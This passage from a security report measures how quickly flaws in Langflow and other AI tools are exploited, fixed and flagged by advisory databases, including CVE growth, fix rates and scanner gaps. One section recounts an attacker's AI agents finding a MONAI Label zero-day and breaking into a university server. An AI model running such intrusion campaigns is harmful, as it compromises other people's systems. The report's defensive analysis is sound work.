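Reiter and colleagues list 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had used by August 2026, but before 2026 they knew of only one. VulnCheck added seven of the 12 to its catalogue between 8 June and 11 August, including one with a CVE number from 2024. Attacks on CVE-2026-0768 followed at the end of August. Attackers seem to have become interested in Langflow and then worked through its known flaws, old and new. If so, a long delay between a flaw's publication and its first use may depend more on when attackers became interested in Langflow than on the flaw itself.

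VulnCheck also began watching more closely in 2026, when it set up its Langflow canaries. Attackers may have used some of the older flaws earlier than the records show.

The second break-in that Reiter and colleagues describe supports the idea that attackers work through a list. On 22 April 2026, an attacker entered a canary through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that Langflow had fixed a year earlier. The attacker began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and switched off the machine's audit log on 10 June. On 23 June, the attacker used a newer flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install another program, and then searched for other targets from the same machine.

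Attackers may have been using the weakness in CVE-2026-0768 for months before anyone recorded an attack under that number. Both this flaw and the related CVE-2026-0770 let a stranger send Python code to the same check, so a honeypot operator might file the same request under either number. CVE-2026-0770 has been in VulnCheck's catalogue since 14 February, although Resecurity dates the first attacks on it to 27 June.

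Attackers had certainly targeted the code check before. In May 2025, CISA listed CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the same place, as exploited. Langflow 1.3.0 added a login requirement, but the Zero Day Initiative later found that strangers could still run code through the check in version 1.4.2. A default setting that Srivastava describes may explain this. It gives administrator access to anyone who asks for it, so a login requirement does little to protect a server with that setting.

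The flaw in CrowdSec's report, CVE-2026-33497, let a stranger read files on the server, including the key that signs login tokens. An attacker with that key could forge an administrator's login. GitHub published the advisory on 20 March 2026, with a one-line proof of concept. CrowdSec recorded the first attempt on 19 August, 152 days later, and had seen attempts from 275 IP addresses by the end of the month. About two-thirds of the addresses it examined belonged to Amazon's cloud service, most of them in Dublin, which suggests that a few operators were renting many machines.

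CrowdSec concludes that attackers began exploiting the flaw five months after the advisory. But its detection rule started on 3 August, so the lack of earlier matches is weak evidence that attacks had not begun before then. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August, eight days before CrowdSec's first match.

Official warnings often came even later. By late August, CISA had added six of VulnCheck's 12 flaws to its KEV catalogue. It listed one on the same day as VulnCheck, but was six days behind on CVE-2026-33017 and 157 days behind on CVE-2026-0770. An operator who waited for CISA's listings would have learned of some flaws late and had no warning about the other six. CISA's conditions for listing a flaw may explain some of the delay.

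### Flaws with few or no recorded attacks

Most published flaws in AI tools have no recorded attacks. The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or about 50. The true share could be lower, because Expel's broad definition of evidence includes published proofs of concept and high scores from a system that predicts attacks. It could also be higher, since Expel counts six exploited flaws in Langflow, half as many as VulnCheck does, but it is probably still small.

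Langflow is unusual even among AI tools. Expel tracks 121 Langflow flaws, and VulnCheck's 12 would be about 10% of them. Expel lists three flaws with evidence of exploitation for each of the other nine tools in its comparison. These are the same three it discusses in detail, so the figures probably reflect how many it chose to examine.

One of those tools is Flowise, another open-source program for building AI workflows visually. In CVE-2025-59528, Flowise passed the settings for connecting an outside tool to a function that runs text as code. Flowise did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server could supply those settings. The case supports the view that missing logins make AI tools easy targets. Expel names the flaw as one to fix first and advises users to update from version 3.0.5, but it gives no date for a first attack, so the case doesn't show how long attackers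 waited after the fix.

### MONAI Label: the attacker found it first

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before an advisory is published. MONAI Label is an open-source tool for labelling medical images with AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that in September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in the tool and broke into a university's server.

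The attacker gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to get control of a command shell. On the server running MONAI Label, the agents examined the application, found a file upload feature and tested one of its fields for path traversal. About 11 minutes after starting on the application, they were writing files to the server.

Much more is known about this attack than a honeypot could have recorded, because on 10 September Amazon found the attacker's control server open to the internet without a login, with the agents' instructions and output on it. The records include failed attempts, such as about 16 hours spent on one university's database and more than 30,000 password combinations tried on another machine. The whole campaign lasted about 48 hours, so the 11 minutes were a small and unusually successful part of it.

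Amazon published its report on 20 November, 71 days after it found the server. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch. MONAI Label users had been exposed for at least ten weeks before the public warning.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The table compares four Langflow flaws that attackers could exploit without a password. Where two dates appear, the earlier comes from VulnCheck's catalogue and the later from Resecurity or CrowdSec.

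| Flaw | Proof of concept | Direct result of an attack | Advisory | First recorded attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | In the advisory | Runs code | 16 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | About 2 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Published separately | Runs code | 9 January 2026 | 14 February or 27 June 2026 | 36 or 169 days |
| CVE-2026-33497 | In the advisory | Reads files | 20 March 2026 | 11 or 19 August 2026 | 144 or 152 days |
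| CVE-2026-0768 | None known | Runs code | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 232 days |

Ease of attack does not explain the differences in timing, because a single request could be enough to exploit each flaw. Srivastava told The Hacker News that his was "extremely easy" to exploit, but CVE-2026-33497 took only one line to exploit and had no recorded attacks for almost five months.

Detail in the advisory may matter more. The fastest case had a complete example in its advisory. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* quotes VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon as saying that CVE-2026-0768 still had no known public proof of concept when the attacks began. But the advisory for CVE-2026-33497 also had a working example, so detail alone was not enough. That flaw gave an attacker a key instead of immediate control of the server, and version 1.7.1 had already fixed it. Attackers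 may have preferred a flaw that gave them immediate control and worked on every release.

Ready-made tools could also speed up attacks. The first requests against CVE-2026-33017 appeared to come from Nuclei, a free scanner that uses short templates describing how to test for a flaw. The official collection had no template for this flaw, so someone had probably written one privately within days. For CVE-2026-33497, a public template appeared on 13 July, about a month before the first recorded attacks. This timing is consistent with the template helping attackers, but the evidence is weak because records from before August are missing.

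The number of exposed servers is hard to judge. Sysdig infers a large number from Langflow's 145,000 stars on GitHub, but people can star a project without running it. VulnCheck's count of hundreds of vulnerable servers is better evidence, although it was made months later and covers only servers VulnCheck can detect. Even a few hundred servers may be worth attacking if they hold keys to cloud accounts and paid AI services. In the MONAI Label case, the attacker started with a list of targets and let the agents look for flaws, so the tool's popularity hardly mattered.

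Four flaws in one product can't show how soon attackers generally use published flaws in AI tools. A fairer test would be to set up honeypots for every serious flaw in an AI tool on the day its advisory comes out, run them for a year, and publish all the results, including those for flaws that nobody attacked.

People who publish a flaw have to decide whether to include a working example of the attack. Operators mainly need to know which versions are affected and how to protect themselves, so Langflow's maintainers could have left the example out until 1.9.0 was ready. But eight days after the first attack, Engelberg and Ouzan used the public example to show that 1.8.2 was unsafe. Without it, more operators might have trusted that version for longer. The maintainers could have given the example privately to a few testers, but that might have gained only a little time, since Madhavapeddy's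 agents had needed only a rough idea of a flaw to build a working exploit.

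## What the whole body of CVE records shows

Researchers studied Langflow's flaws closely because attackers were using them, so those cases can't show what usually happens to a published flaw. Lbath and colleagues looked for changes across software of every kind. They started with the complete CVE list as of 31 October 2026, which held 304,028 records published since 2018. They added dates from Zero Day Initiative advisories, Google Chrome's bug tracker, three collections of exploit code and CISA's KEV catalogue.

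### More than twice as many records

CNAs published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Forecasters had expected much less growth. VulDB had forecast just over 55,000 records for 2026. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave a median forecast of 59,427, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST later raised its forecast to about 66,000 (SecurityBrief, 2026). *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected 5,784 records for October, about a third of the actual number. If November and December match October, the year's total will be almost 124,000, above the top of FIRST's February range.

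The number of records can rise without any increase in flaws in the code. FIRST's researchers attributed the early rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, including AI-assisted discovery, a 449% increase in the volume of GitHub advisories and a 3,119% increase in VulnCheck's activity as a CNA. Gamblin also mentions a backfill campaign at GitHub, which adds flaws found in earlier years to the 2026 count. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) links an earlier jump, of 6,130 vulnerabilities in 2021, to new CNAs that cover plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites.

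Six CNAs (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) produced two-thirds of the 2026 increase. But Lbath and colleagues also found increases at about two-thirds of the largest CNAs and in every class of flaw, so new habits at GitHub and VulnCheck can't fully explain the increase. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found a recent acceleration at only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs. That test was stricter, because a CNA whose output had grown steadily for years would not pass it.

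The increase was largest among CNAs that cover their own software. They published 2.8 times as many records as in the same months of 2025, whereas their output had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year since 2019. Third-party CNAs, which had been growing faster since 2022, published 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues infer that software owners have gained the most from AI-assisted discovery so far because they already had access to their code.

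That inference fits Oracle, Chrome and Microsoft better than it fits volunteer projects. The researchers sorted records by the labels the CVE Program gives each CNA, such as "vendor" or "open source", not by who wrote the affected software. GitHub issued the record for Pelmet, so whether that record counts as the owner's or a third party's would depend on GitHub's label.

Few records show what part AI played in finding a flaw. In 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026. That difference is less than 5% of the total increase in records. AI's real contribution must be larger, because most records name no tool.

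The flaws also look more serious. The share of records with a high or critical score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the rise remains when the mix of CNAs is held at 2025 levels. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved as the total has grown. Both can be true because "critical" covers only scores of 9.0 and above, while Lbath and colleagues counted everything from 7.0. They used each CNA's own score where there was one, so harsher scoring by CNAs could explain part of the rise.

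### More finders, most of them new

CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, 2.6 times the 3,987 credited a year earlier. The number of records that name a finder rose only 2.1-fold, so the average finder was credited in fewer records. A few very productive teams could not have produced that pattern alone.

First-time finders received 70% of the credits in the 2026 records, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues counted a name as new if no record since 2018 had credited it, so an experienced researcher who began to sign as a company would count as new. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and the share of first-time finders may be different in the rest.

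AI tools are a likely cause of the change, but people also have other reasons to seek their first credit, such as needing a CVE number to graduate. Maintainers now get more reports from people they have never heard of, so they can less often use a finder's track record to decide which to read first.

### Time to fix, for the flaws that got a fix

The Zero Day Initiative's median time from report to fix has not changed noticeably since 2016. The yearly medians range from 96 to 119 days, the same figures that suggested a deadline effect. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of 14,738 advisories, spreading the sample across the quarters in which the advisories came out. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system.

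The stable median is weak evidence about the flood of reports in 2026, because a flaw reported in October and fixed after a typical 100 days would not enter the data until January 2027. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, past the 120-day deadline. But the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the high median could be due to chance.

Chrome has become slightly faster at fixing reported flaws. Its median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It fixed flaws whose reports credit an AI system in 16 to 26 days. Chrome has a paid security team, though, so its times are a poor guide to how quickly two volunteers could fix flaws.

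### How many reports lead to a fix

These medians exclude unfixed flaws, so Lbath and colleagues collected the share of reports fixed in several programmes and grouped the programmes by how their reports reached maintainers. Google's OSS-Fuzz tests projects continuously as part of their own development. Curated programmes send a modest number of selected reports to outside maintainers, and bulk programmes send hundreds or thousands.

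| Programme | Route | Counted | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Owner's own workflow | Within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team | Curated | To February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | To October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | To February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel | Bulk | Within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
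| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | Bulk | To November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | Bulk | To November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | To November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW | Bulk | To June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the curated reports but only 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. About half of the AI flaws on huntr's public pages had a fix. The programmes differ in too many other ways to conclude that finders could get more flaws fixed just by sending fewer, better reports.

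One difference is how long maintainers have had to fix the flaws. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, 97 of them patched, according to figures greg k-h quoted at the time. By 2 November, it showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, even though more than two-thirds of the reports were less than six months old. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of those.

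The reports also differ in accuracy. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2%. Reports that Anthropic sent directly had no such check and may contain false alarms, which leave maintainers nothing to fix. Bounty programmes judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports to be genuine, so some of its unfixed reports probably needed no fix.

Even the count of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck found several patches in Anthropic's ledger that came out before Anthropic reported the flaws. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves or heard of them from someone else.

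The two Anthropic rows come closest to a fair comparison, because Anthropic found all the flaws with its own models. Maintainers fixed a quarter of the reports that a firm had checked and a twentieth of the others. The checking may have helped, for instance by giving maintainers a clearer account of the flaw. But Anthropic also prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws when it sends findings through the firms, and maintainers might have fixed those sooner anyway.

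Low fix rates predate language models, since syzbot's figures cover 2019 to 2023. Maintainers replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, or 71%, so silence is not the main obstacle there, though a reply doesn't mean the flaw will be fixed. VulDB, by contrast, gets no response to more than 90% of its notices. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic for its unchecked findings, which made them more likely to reply. Even so, VulDB's figure is a poor guide to how maintainers treat reports in general.

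### Time from record to attack

The delay between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue has not clearly shortened. Among flaws listed within 90 days of the record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. The 2026 figures cover records published up to mid-July, which leaves enough time for a listing to appear.

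Public exploit code did not appear sooner in 2026 either. The median delay after the CVE record was five days, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues searched Exploit-DB, Metasploit and dedicated GitHub repositories, so they would have missed a working example in an advisory, like Langflow's, or in a public issue, like CowAgent's. If more finders now publish examples that way, exploit code could be appearing sooner than they measured.

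Other researchers have found much larger changes. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its own catalogue in the first half of 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces the Zero Day Clock, a chart that groups exploited flaws by year of publication.

| Source | Flaws included | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Listed by CISA within 90 days of the record | Median time from record to listing | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
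| Garrity | Added to VulnCheck's catalogue, whatever their age | Median time from record to evidence of attack | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in early 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, by year of publication | Mean time to first public exploit | 2.3 years for 2018, about 3 hours for 2026 so far |

The 90-day limit explains much of the gap between 80 days and 2 to 5 days. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 116 of the 495 flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day of publication and another 75 within the following month. The other 304 took longer, 55 of them more than four years. If Garrity had kept only the 191 that took a month or less, the median would have been zero days, because 61% of those had evidence by the day of publication. A limit removes slow cases, but it is better for detecting a trend because it gives flaws from every year the same time to be exploited.

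The Zero Day Clock has no such protection. Suppose attackers always exploit half of the flaws they use one week after publication and the other half two years after. For flaws published in 2018, the mean would be about a year. For flaws published in 2026 and counted on 1 July that year, the slow half would not have appeared yet, so the mean would be a week. The chart would show a collapse even though attackers' behaviour had not changed.

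*Certifying Ghosts* also gives medians from the European Union's vulnerability database, which fall from about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 to 3–11 days for those published in 2024–2026. Nearly all of these exploited flaws are also in CISA's catalogue, which opened only in November 2021, about 500 days after the middle of 2020. If the European dates follow CISA's, much of the early delay may be due to the catalogue not having opened yet.

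The fall from 120 to 80 days that Garrity found is harder to dismiss, but the rapid growth in new records could have contributed to it. When there are more new flaws, attackers have more recent ones to choose from, so the typical exploited flaw is newer even if nobody works faster. Garrity also found that the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, similar to 2024 and 2025.

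Attackers may have become faster before AI could help them much. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates by the security company Mandiant that the first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but only five days after it in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimated that the first observed attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

### How attacks within hours fit these medians

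Lbath and colleagues' median of several days measures the time from the CVE record to CISA's listing, so it is consistent with the attack on Langflow within 20 hours of an entry in GitHub's database. CISA listed the Langflow flaw five days after its CVE record, at the slow end of the normal range, but the first recorded attack came two days before that record.

The median can leave out slow cases. CVE-2026-0768, the Langflow flaw with no recorded attack for more than seven months, was not in CISA's catalogue at the start of September 2026. It had already missed the 90-day limit by then, so a later listing would not change the median.

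The KEV catalogue covers only flaws that someone has caught attackers using, and honeypot operators tend to write about striking cases. Neither source covers the typical flaw, which has no recorded attack and therefore no measurable time to attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its catalogue for every 100 new CVE records, down from 2.7 in late 2023. Attackers will exploit some of the new flaws later, but even a large increase would leave most flaws without a recorded attack.

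The median is a poor estimate of how many days an operator has to upgrade. Most published flaws will never need an emergency response. But among those CISA lists within 90 days, about a quarter are on the list by the day the CVE record appears, so even a very fast upgrade may come too late.

The stable figures also have more than one possible explanation. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled the extra flaws without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet use AI widely or in ways that appear in the catalogues. Demonstrations have gone further than the recorded attacks. For example, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

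### Counting AI tools alone

Nobody has published these measures for AI tools alone. The available counts are partial, and their totals depend heavily on what qualifies as an AI tool. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records for 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. Over half of their records from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics chips and other hardware, including drivers. Their category for agents grew from 74 records to 263. They forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for 2026, using data from before the surge.

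A count by the security company Safety covers software closer to the kind that Pelmet represents. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* examined all 1,352 advisories that GitHub had reviewed for Python packages in the first half of 2026. AI tools accounted for 347 of them, and their share rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. One agent framework, PraisonAI, had 120 advisories, including 38 published on a single day. Without PraisonAI, the monthly number for AI tools still rose from 16 to 47, so one intensive audit does not explain the growth.

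Path traversal and missing authorisation were the most common flaws, at 12% each. That resembles huntr's data more than the academic audits.

One-fifth of the AI advisories had no CVE number, compared with one-tenth of those for other Python software. The CVE list, and every measurement based on it, therefore leaves out a larger share of the known flaws in AI tools.

Among the seven AI packages with the most advisories, 250 of 261 advisories (96%) named a fixed version. The share of all reported flaws that maintainers of AI tools fix could be different, because maintainers often publish a GitHub advisory only when the fix is ready. The seven packages also have active maintainers, and Costa did not check fixes for the less prominent packages.

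There is less data on attacks. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products among the 495. At least two of them, both in Langflow, were missing from CISA's catalogue, so the review's timing figures could not include them. VulnCheck compared ten categories of technology and identified four where attacks came faster, including security tools and developer tools. AI was not one of the four, but 28 flaws are too few to show how quickly attacks on AI tools usually come.

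Researchers still lack a set of flaws in AI tools with four dates for each: the private report, the public notice, the first fixed release and the first known attack. Costa's 347 advisories could be a starting list, and the projects' release pages would supply most of the fix dates. Maintainers and finders would have to provide the report dates, because public records almost never include them.

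## How fixes and warnings reach the people who run the software

The upgrade date is the only one of the six dates in Pelmet's story that differs for every operator. After the two volunteers release a corrected version, the travel company stays exposed until someone there installs it. The fix reaches the company through a package registry and the warning through a chain of databases, so one can arrive long before the other.

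### From a release to a running program

Suppose the volunteers fix the calculator in Pelmet 3.3 and upload it to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. Programmers can download the new version, but PyPI does not push it to existing installations. The travel company's engineer has pinned Pelmet, which means she told the installer to use exactly version 3.1 so that a new release can't unexpectedly break the email sorter. Pinning also protects the company if someone hijacks a maintainer's account and uploads a malicious release. But every rebuild will install the vulnerable version until she changes the pinned version.

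Many users never chose Pelmet. A hotel chain might run a chatbot product that uses Pelmet internally, which makes Pelmet an indirect dependency. If the chatbot's makers require a version below 3.3, the hotel chain has to wait for them to lift that limit or risk breaking the product. Other developers may have copied the calculator's code into their own programs. Pelmet isn't in those programs' package lists, so a scanner that reads the lists won't find the flaw, and upgrading Pelmet won't remove it.

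Operators often run AI tools in containers. Each container starts from an image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. An image built in May contains May's version of Pelmet, however often the operator restarts the container. To install a fix, someone has to build a new image and replace the running containers. On a self-hosted server, that may be nobody's job. The employee who set up a workflow builder for a trial may have left the company, but the server may still be online and contain the keys to a cloud account.

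Operating system updates seldom cover open-source AI tools. On its page *CVE-2026-59726*, the Linux distribution Debian marks a flaw in the agent platform Ruflo "NOT-FOR-US", its label for software it doesn't supply. An administrator who installs every Debian update would still have to upgrade Ruflo separately.

Software that updates itself skips most of these steps. In September 2025, Anthropic announced a flaw that could let Claude Code run code from a folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. According to GCVE's *GHSA-2jjv-qf24-vfm4* (2025), users with standard automatic updates already had the fix, while others had to install it themselves. Automatic updates suit a program on one person's laptop better than a library inside a company's product, where an untested change could stop the business.

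### How a scanner matches a package to a record

The travel company's scanner lists the packages on each computer, for example version 3.1 of the PyPI package "pelmet". It searches an advisory database for records with the same registry and package name, then checks whether 3.1 is in the range of affected versions. It raises an alert only if the registry, name and version all match.

Many records lack some of this information. Upsonic, an open-source agent framework, has two entries in OSV for the same path traversal flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-67* (2025), which comes from an advisory database for Python packages, lists the PyPI package name, "upsonic", and the first fixed version, 0.56.0, both of which a scanner can use directly.

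OSV's *CVE-2025-6278* (2025), converted automatically from VulDB's CVE record, gives the address of Upsonic's source code and a range of commits (saved changes to that code), but no package name. The range helps people who run a copy of the source code, but an installed package usually doesn't show which commit it came from.

The NVD identifies software by a product code made from the names of the vendor and the product. For Upsonic, both names are "upsonic", so a scanner can easily guess the package. Guessing is harder for CowAgent, whose product name in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-6129* (2026) is "chatgpt-on-wechat Cowagent". A project can also have several package names. Costa found that PraisonAI's advisories were spread across three package names, so an operator who searched for only one could miss some advisories.

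### One record in four databases

VulDB assigned the CVE number for the flaw in Upsonic, which lets an attacker reach other folders through the name of an uploaded file. The table combines dates from OSV, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6278* (2025) and GCVE's *GHSA-8JF4-FCJR-68C2* (2025).

| Time (UTC) | Database | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025, 20:31 | CVE list | VulDB's record |
| 19 June, 21:15 | NVD | The same text |
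| 19 June, 21:31 | GitHub | The same text, not yet reviewed |
| 8 July, 16:38 | NVD | A product code |
| 9 July, 01:00 | GitHub | The package name and the fixed version, after a review |
| By 9 July, 01:42 | OSV | The package name, the fixed version and a list of affected versions |

The text reached the NVD and GitHub within an hour, but GitHub took another 19 days to add the package data that scanners need. Users who relied on that data probably got no warning during those 19 days, although attackers could already read about the flaw and VulDB had reported from the start that an exploit was public.

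OSV's publication date doesn't show when its entry appeared, because the date matches the NVD's to the second and is evidently a copy. GitHub's reviewed record already links to the Python entry, so that entry must have existed by 9 July.

The databases also give the flaw different severity scores. VulDB scored it 5.5, while OSV shows 9.8 in the Python entry and 2.0 in the converted one. The Python entry's score is based on the assumption that anyone on the internet can attack without an account and do great damage. VulDB assumed that the attacker would be on a nearby network, already have some access, and do limited damage. If the travel company had set its scanner to report only scores of 7.0 and above, the engineer would have seen an alert only if the scanner used the Python entry.

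In April 2026, nine months after GitHub had named the fixed version, VulDB's page *Upsonic up to 0.55.6* still listed no known countermeasure and suggested replacing the product.

### Records that match nothing

Upsonic's record eventually became usable, but others haven't. The record for agno's command injection flaw appeared in the NVD 13 minutes after it appeared in the CVE list, according to GCVE (2025), and in GitHub's database the same day. Six months later, in February 2026, GitHub had still not reviewed it, as exploitDog's *GHSA-r34x-38p8-9whw* (2025) shows. The NVD has deferred it and added no product code.

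In April 2026, VulDB published a code injection flaw in AgenticSeek, another open-source agent. GCVE's *GHSA-8MC4-X5M7-GVC2* (2026), a copy of GitHub's unreviewed record, lists no affected packages. Scanners that match packages therefore can't use the record to detect the flaw, although a person who searches for "agenticSeek" will find it.

VulDB's records also describe affected versions inconsistently. The description of the agno flaw gives the affected versions as "up to 1.7.5", but the part of the record that software reads lists only 1.7.0 to 1.7.5. Upsonic's record has the same mismatch, with "up to 0.55.6" in the description and 0.55.0 to 0.55.6 in the list. A scanner that relies on the list might therefore treat an installation of agno 1.6 as safe, even though the description includes that version.

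Alerts can also miss the newest version of a tool. In September 2026, VulDB published a flaw in OpenAgents that lets an outsider choose a web address for the server to fetch. The maintainer had closed the report as inapplicable, but VulDB wrote that version 0.9.3.post20 still contained the same code. OSV's *CVE-2026-86237* (2026) shows that the conversion software matched versions 0.8.0 through 0.8.19 to the project's source code but listed 0.9.3.post20 as "unresolved". People who had kept OpenAgents up to date were therefore the least likely to get an alert, though they didn't need one if the maintainer is right about the flaw.

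Some projects don't number their releases. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ai-Agents package* includes a flaw in aiwaves-cn's "agents" library and gives a commit as the last affected version. A scanner that reads only a package's version number can't determine whether the package came before or after that commit.

Operators also can't match their software to a missing record, and 44.4% of huntr's AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the NVD. Some scanner companies do their own research to fill such gaps. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* says the company's checks don't depend on the NVD. Tenable is advertising its product there, but a company that writes its own checks can cover a flaw before a public database names the package. It has to choose which flaws to work on, though, and flaws in a little-used agent library are unlikely to be among the first.

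### What the NVD still analyses

The NVD's analysts used to repair many of these records by adding product codes and version ranges. They handled nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. Under its April 2026 policy, NIST first handles exploited flaws and flaws in federal and critical software. SecurityWeek reports that NIST aims to handle entries in the KEV catalogue within a day.

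An agent library will rarely qualify unless a federal agency uses it or someone has already attacked it. The NVD had deferred CowAgent's record by 29 April, 17 days after the record appeared. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category.

Two smaller changes in the policy also affect AI tools. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has supplied one, so a disputed score from VulDB will usually be the only one. It also re-examines an altered record only if it knows the alteration affects its analysis. If Pelmet's volunteers release a fix months after the NVD analysed the flaw, the record may still list the old range of affected versions.

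Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a record, but NIST promises to do so only as resources allow. Pelmet's volunteers would do better to publish a GitHub advisory that names the package and the fixed version. For example, NIST had not assessed the Ruflo record by 19 August 2026, almost six weeks after publication, according to its *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026). But GitHub, as the CNA, had given an exact range from the start (every version below 3.16.3), so operators and scanners could check installed versions against it.

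An exact range is useful only if it is right. For a time, two databases showed Langflow 1.8.2 as safe when it was not.

### How long upgrades take

Operators still have to act on an alert after it arrives. A study of company computers, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that a fix could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

Applied to Pelmet, that pace changes the harm calculation considerably. Earlier, upgrading took 60 days, an average of 400 installations were exposed during that time, and attackers succeeded 48 times. Suppose instead that 800 installations are exposed when the fix comes out and that the same fraction of the remaining ones upgrades each day, so that 90% have done so after 183 days. Half would then have upgraded by day 55, and an average of about 313 would be exposed over the six months:

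183 × 2 × 0.313 ≈ 115 successful attacks

The 67 extra attacks are more than the 48 that a longer embargo prevented in the first example. For a flaw that attackers use at a steady rate, faster upgrading could therefore matter more than the choice between 30 and 90 days of secrecy.

A company's IT department usually manages employees' computers centrally, which should make upgrades faster than on a forgotten server running an AI tool. But a start-up that rebuilds its agent every day with the latest packages could have the fix within hours. Upgrade delays probably vary more for agent libraries than for office software, with more installations upgraded very quickly and more upgraded very late.

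Other numbers describe only part of the delay. VulnCheck's count of vulnerable Langflow servers doesn't give the share that had upgraded. A scan also can't detect a library such as Pelmet if the library runs behind another company's website. The count of popular projects that still supported vulnerable versions of dompdf shows only which versions those projects permitted, and some of their users may have installed a safe one.

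CISA's deadlines for exploited flaws are the dates by which agencies should act, so the three days it allowed for MONAI Label don't show when universities and hospitals upgraded. Researchers could measure upgrade times for self-hosted tools that show their version to visitors. They would need to scan the same servers every week from the day of the fix and count the servers that upgraded separately from those that went offline.

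### AG-UI: five flaws and two fixes

Even upgrading promptly may solve only part of the problem. AG-UI is a protocol, or set of rules, for connecting agents to the web pages where people use them. Its TypeScript client, a package that web developers build into their applications, was downloaded from npm about 718,000 times a week in November 2026, and 173 other packages depended on it. Download counts include automated rebuilds, so the number of users is much smaller.

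On 1 November, five CVE records appeared for versions 0.0.1 to 0.0.58 of the client. CodeReport Global's *AG-UI Client CVEs* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 had fixed two of the flaws and that the other three had no released fix three days later. The site took the status of all five from a report by the security company Brandefense and checked only two of the official records itself.

| CVE number | What can go wrong | Score | Released fix | Suggested protection |
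|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-120233 | A redirect to another server exposes information | 5.3 | None | Accept only known servers and never forward credentials |
| CVE-2026-120234 | A huge error message uses up memory | 4.3 | None | Limit the size of responses |
| CVE-2026-120235 | An unfinished message uses up resources | 4.3 | 1.0.0 | Upgrade |
| CVE-2026-120236 | The client accepts badly formed data | 6.3 | 1.0.0 | Upgrade |
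| CVE-2026-120237 | An interruption with no time limit stalls the agent | 4.3 | None | Require a time limit |

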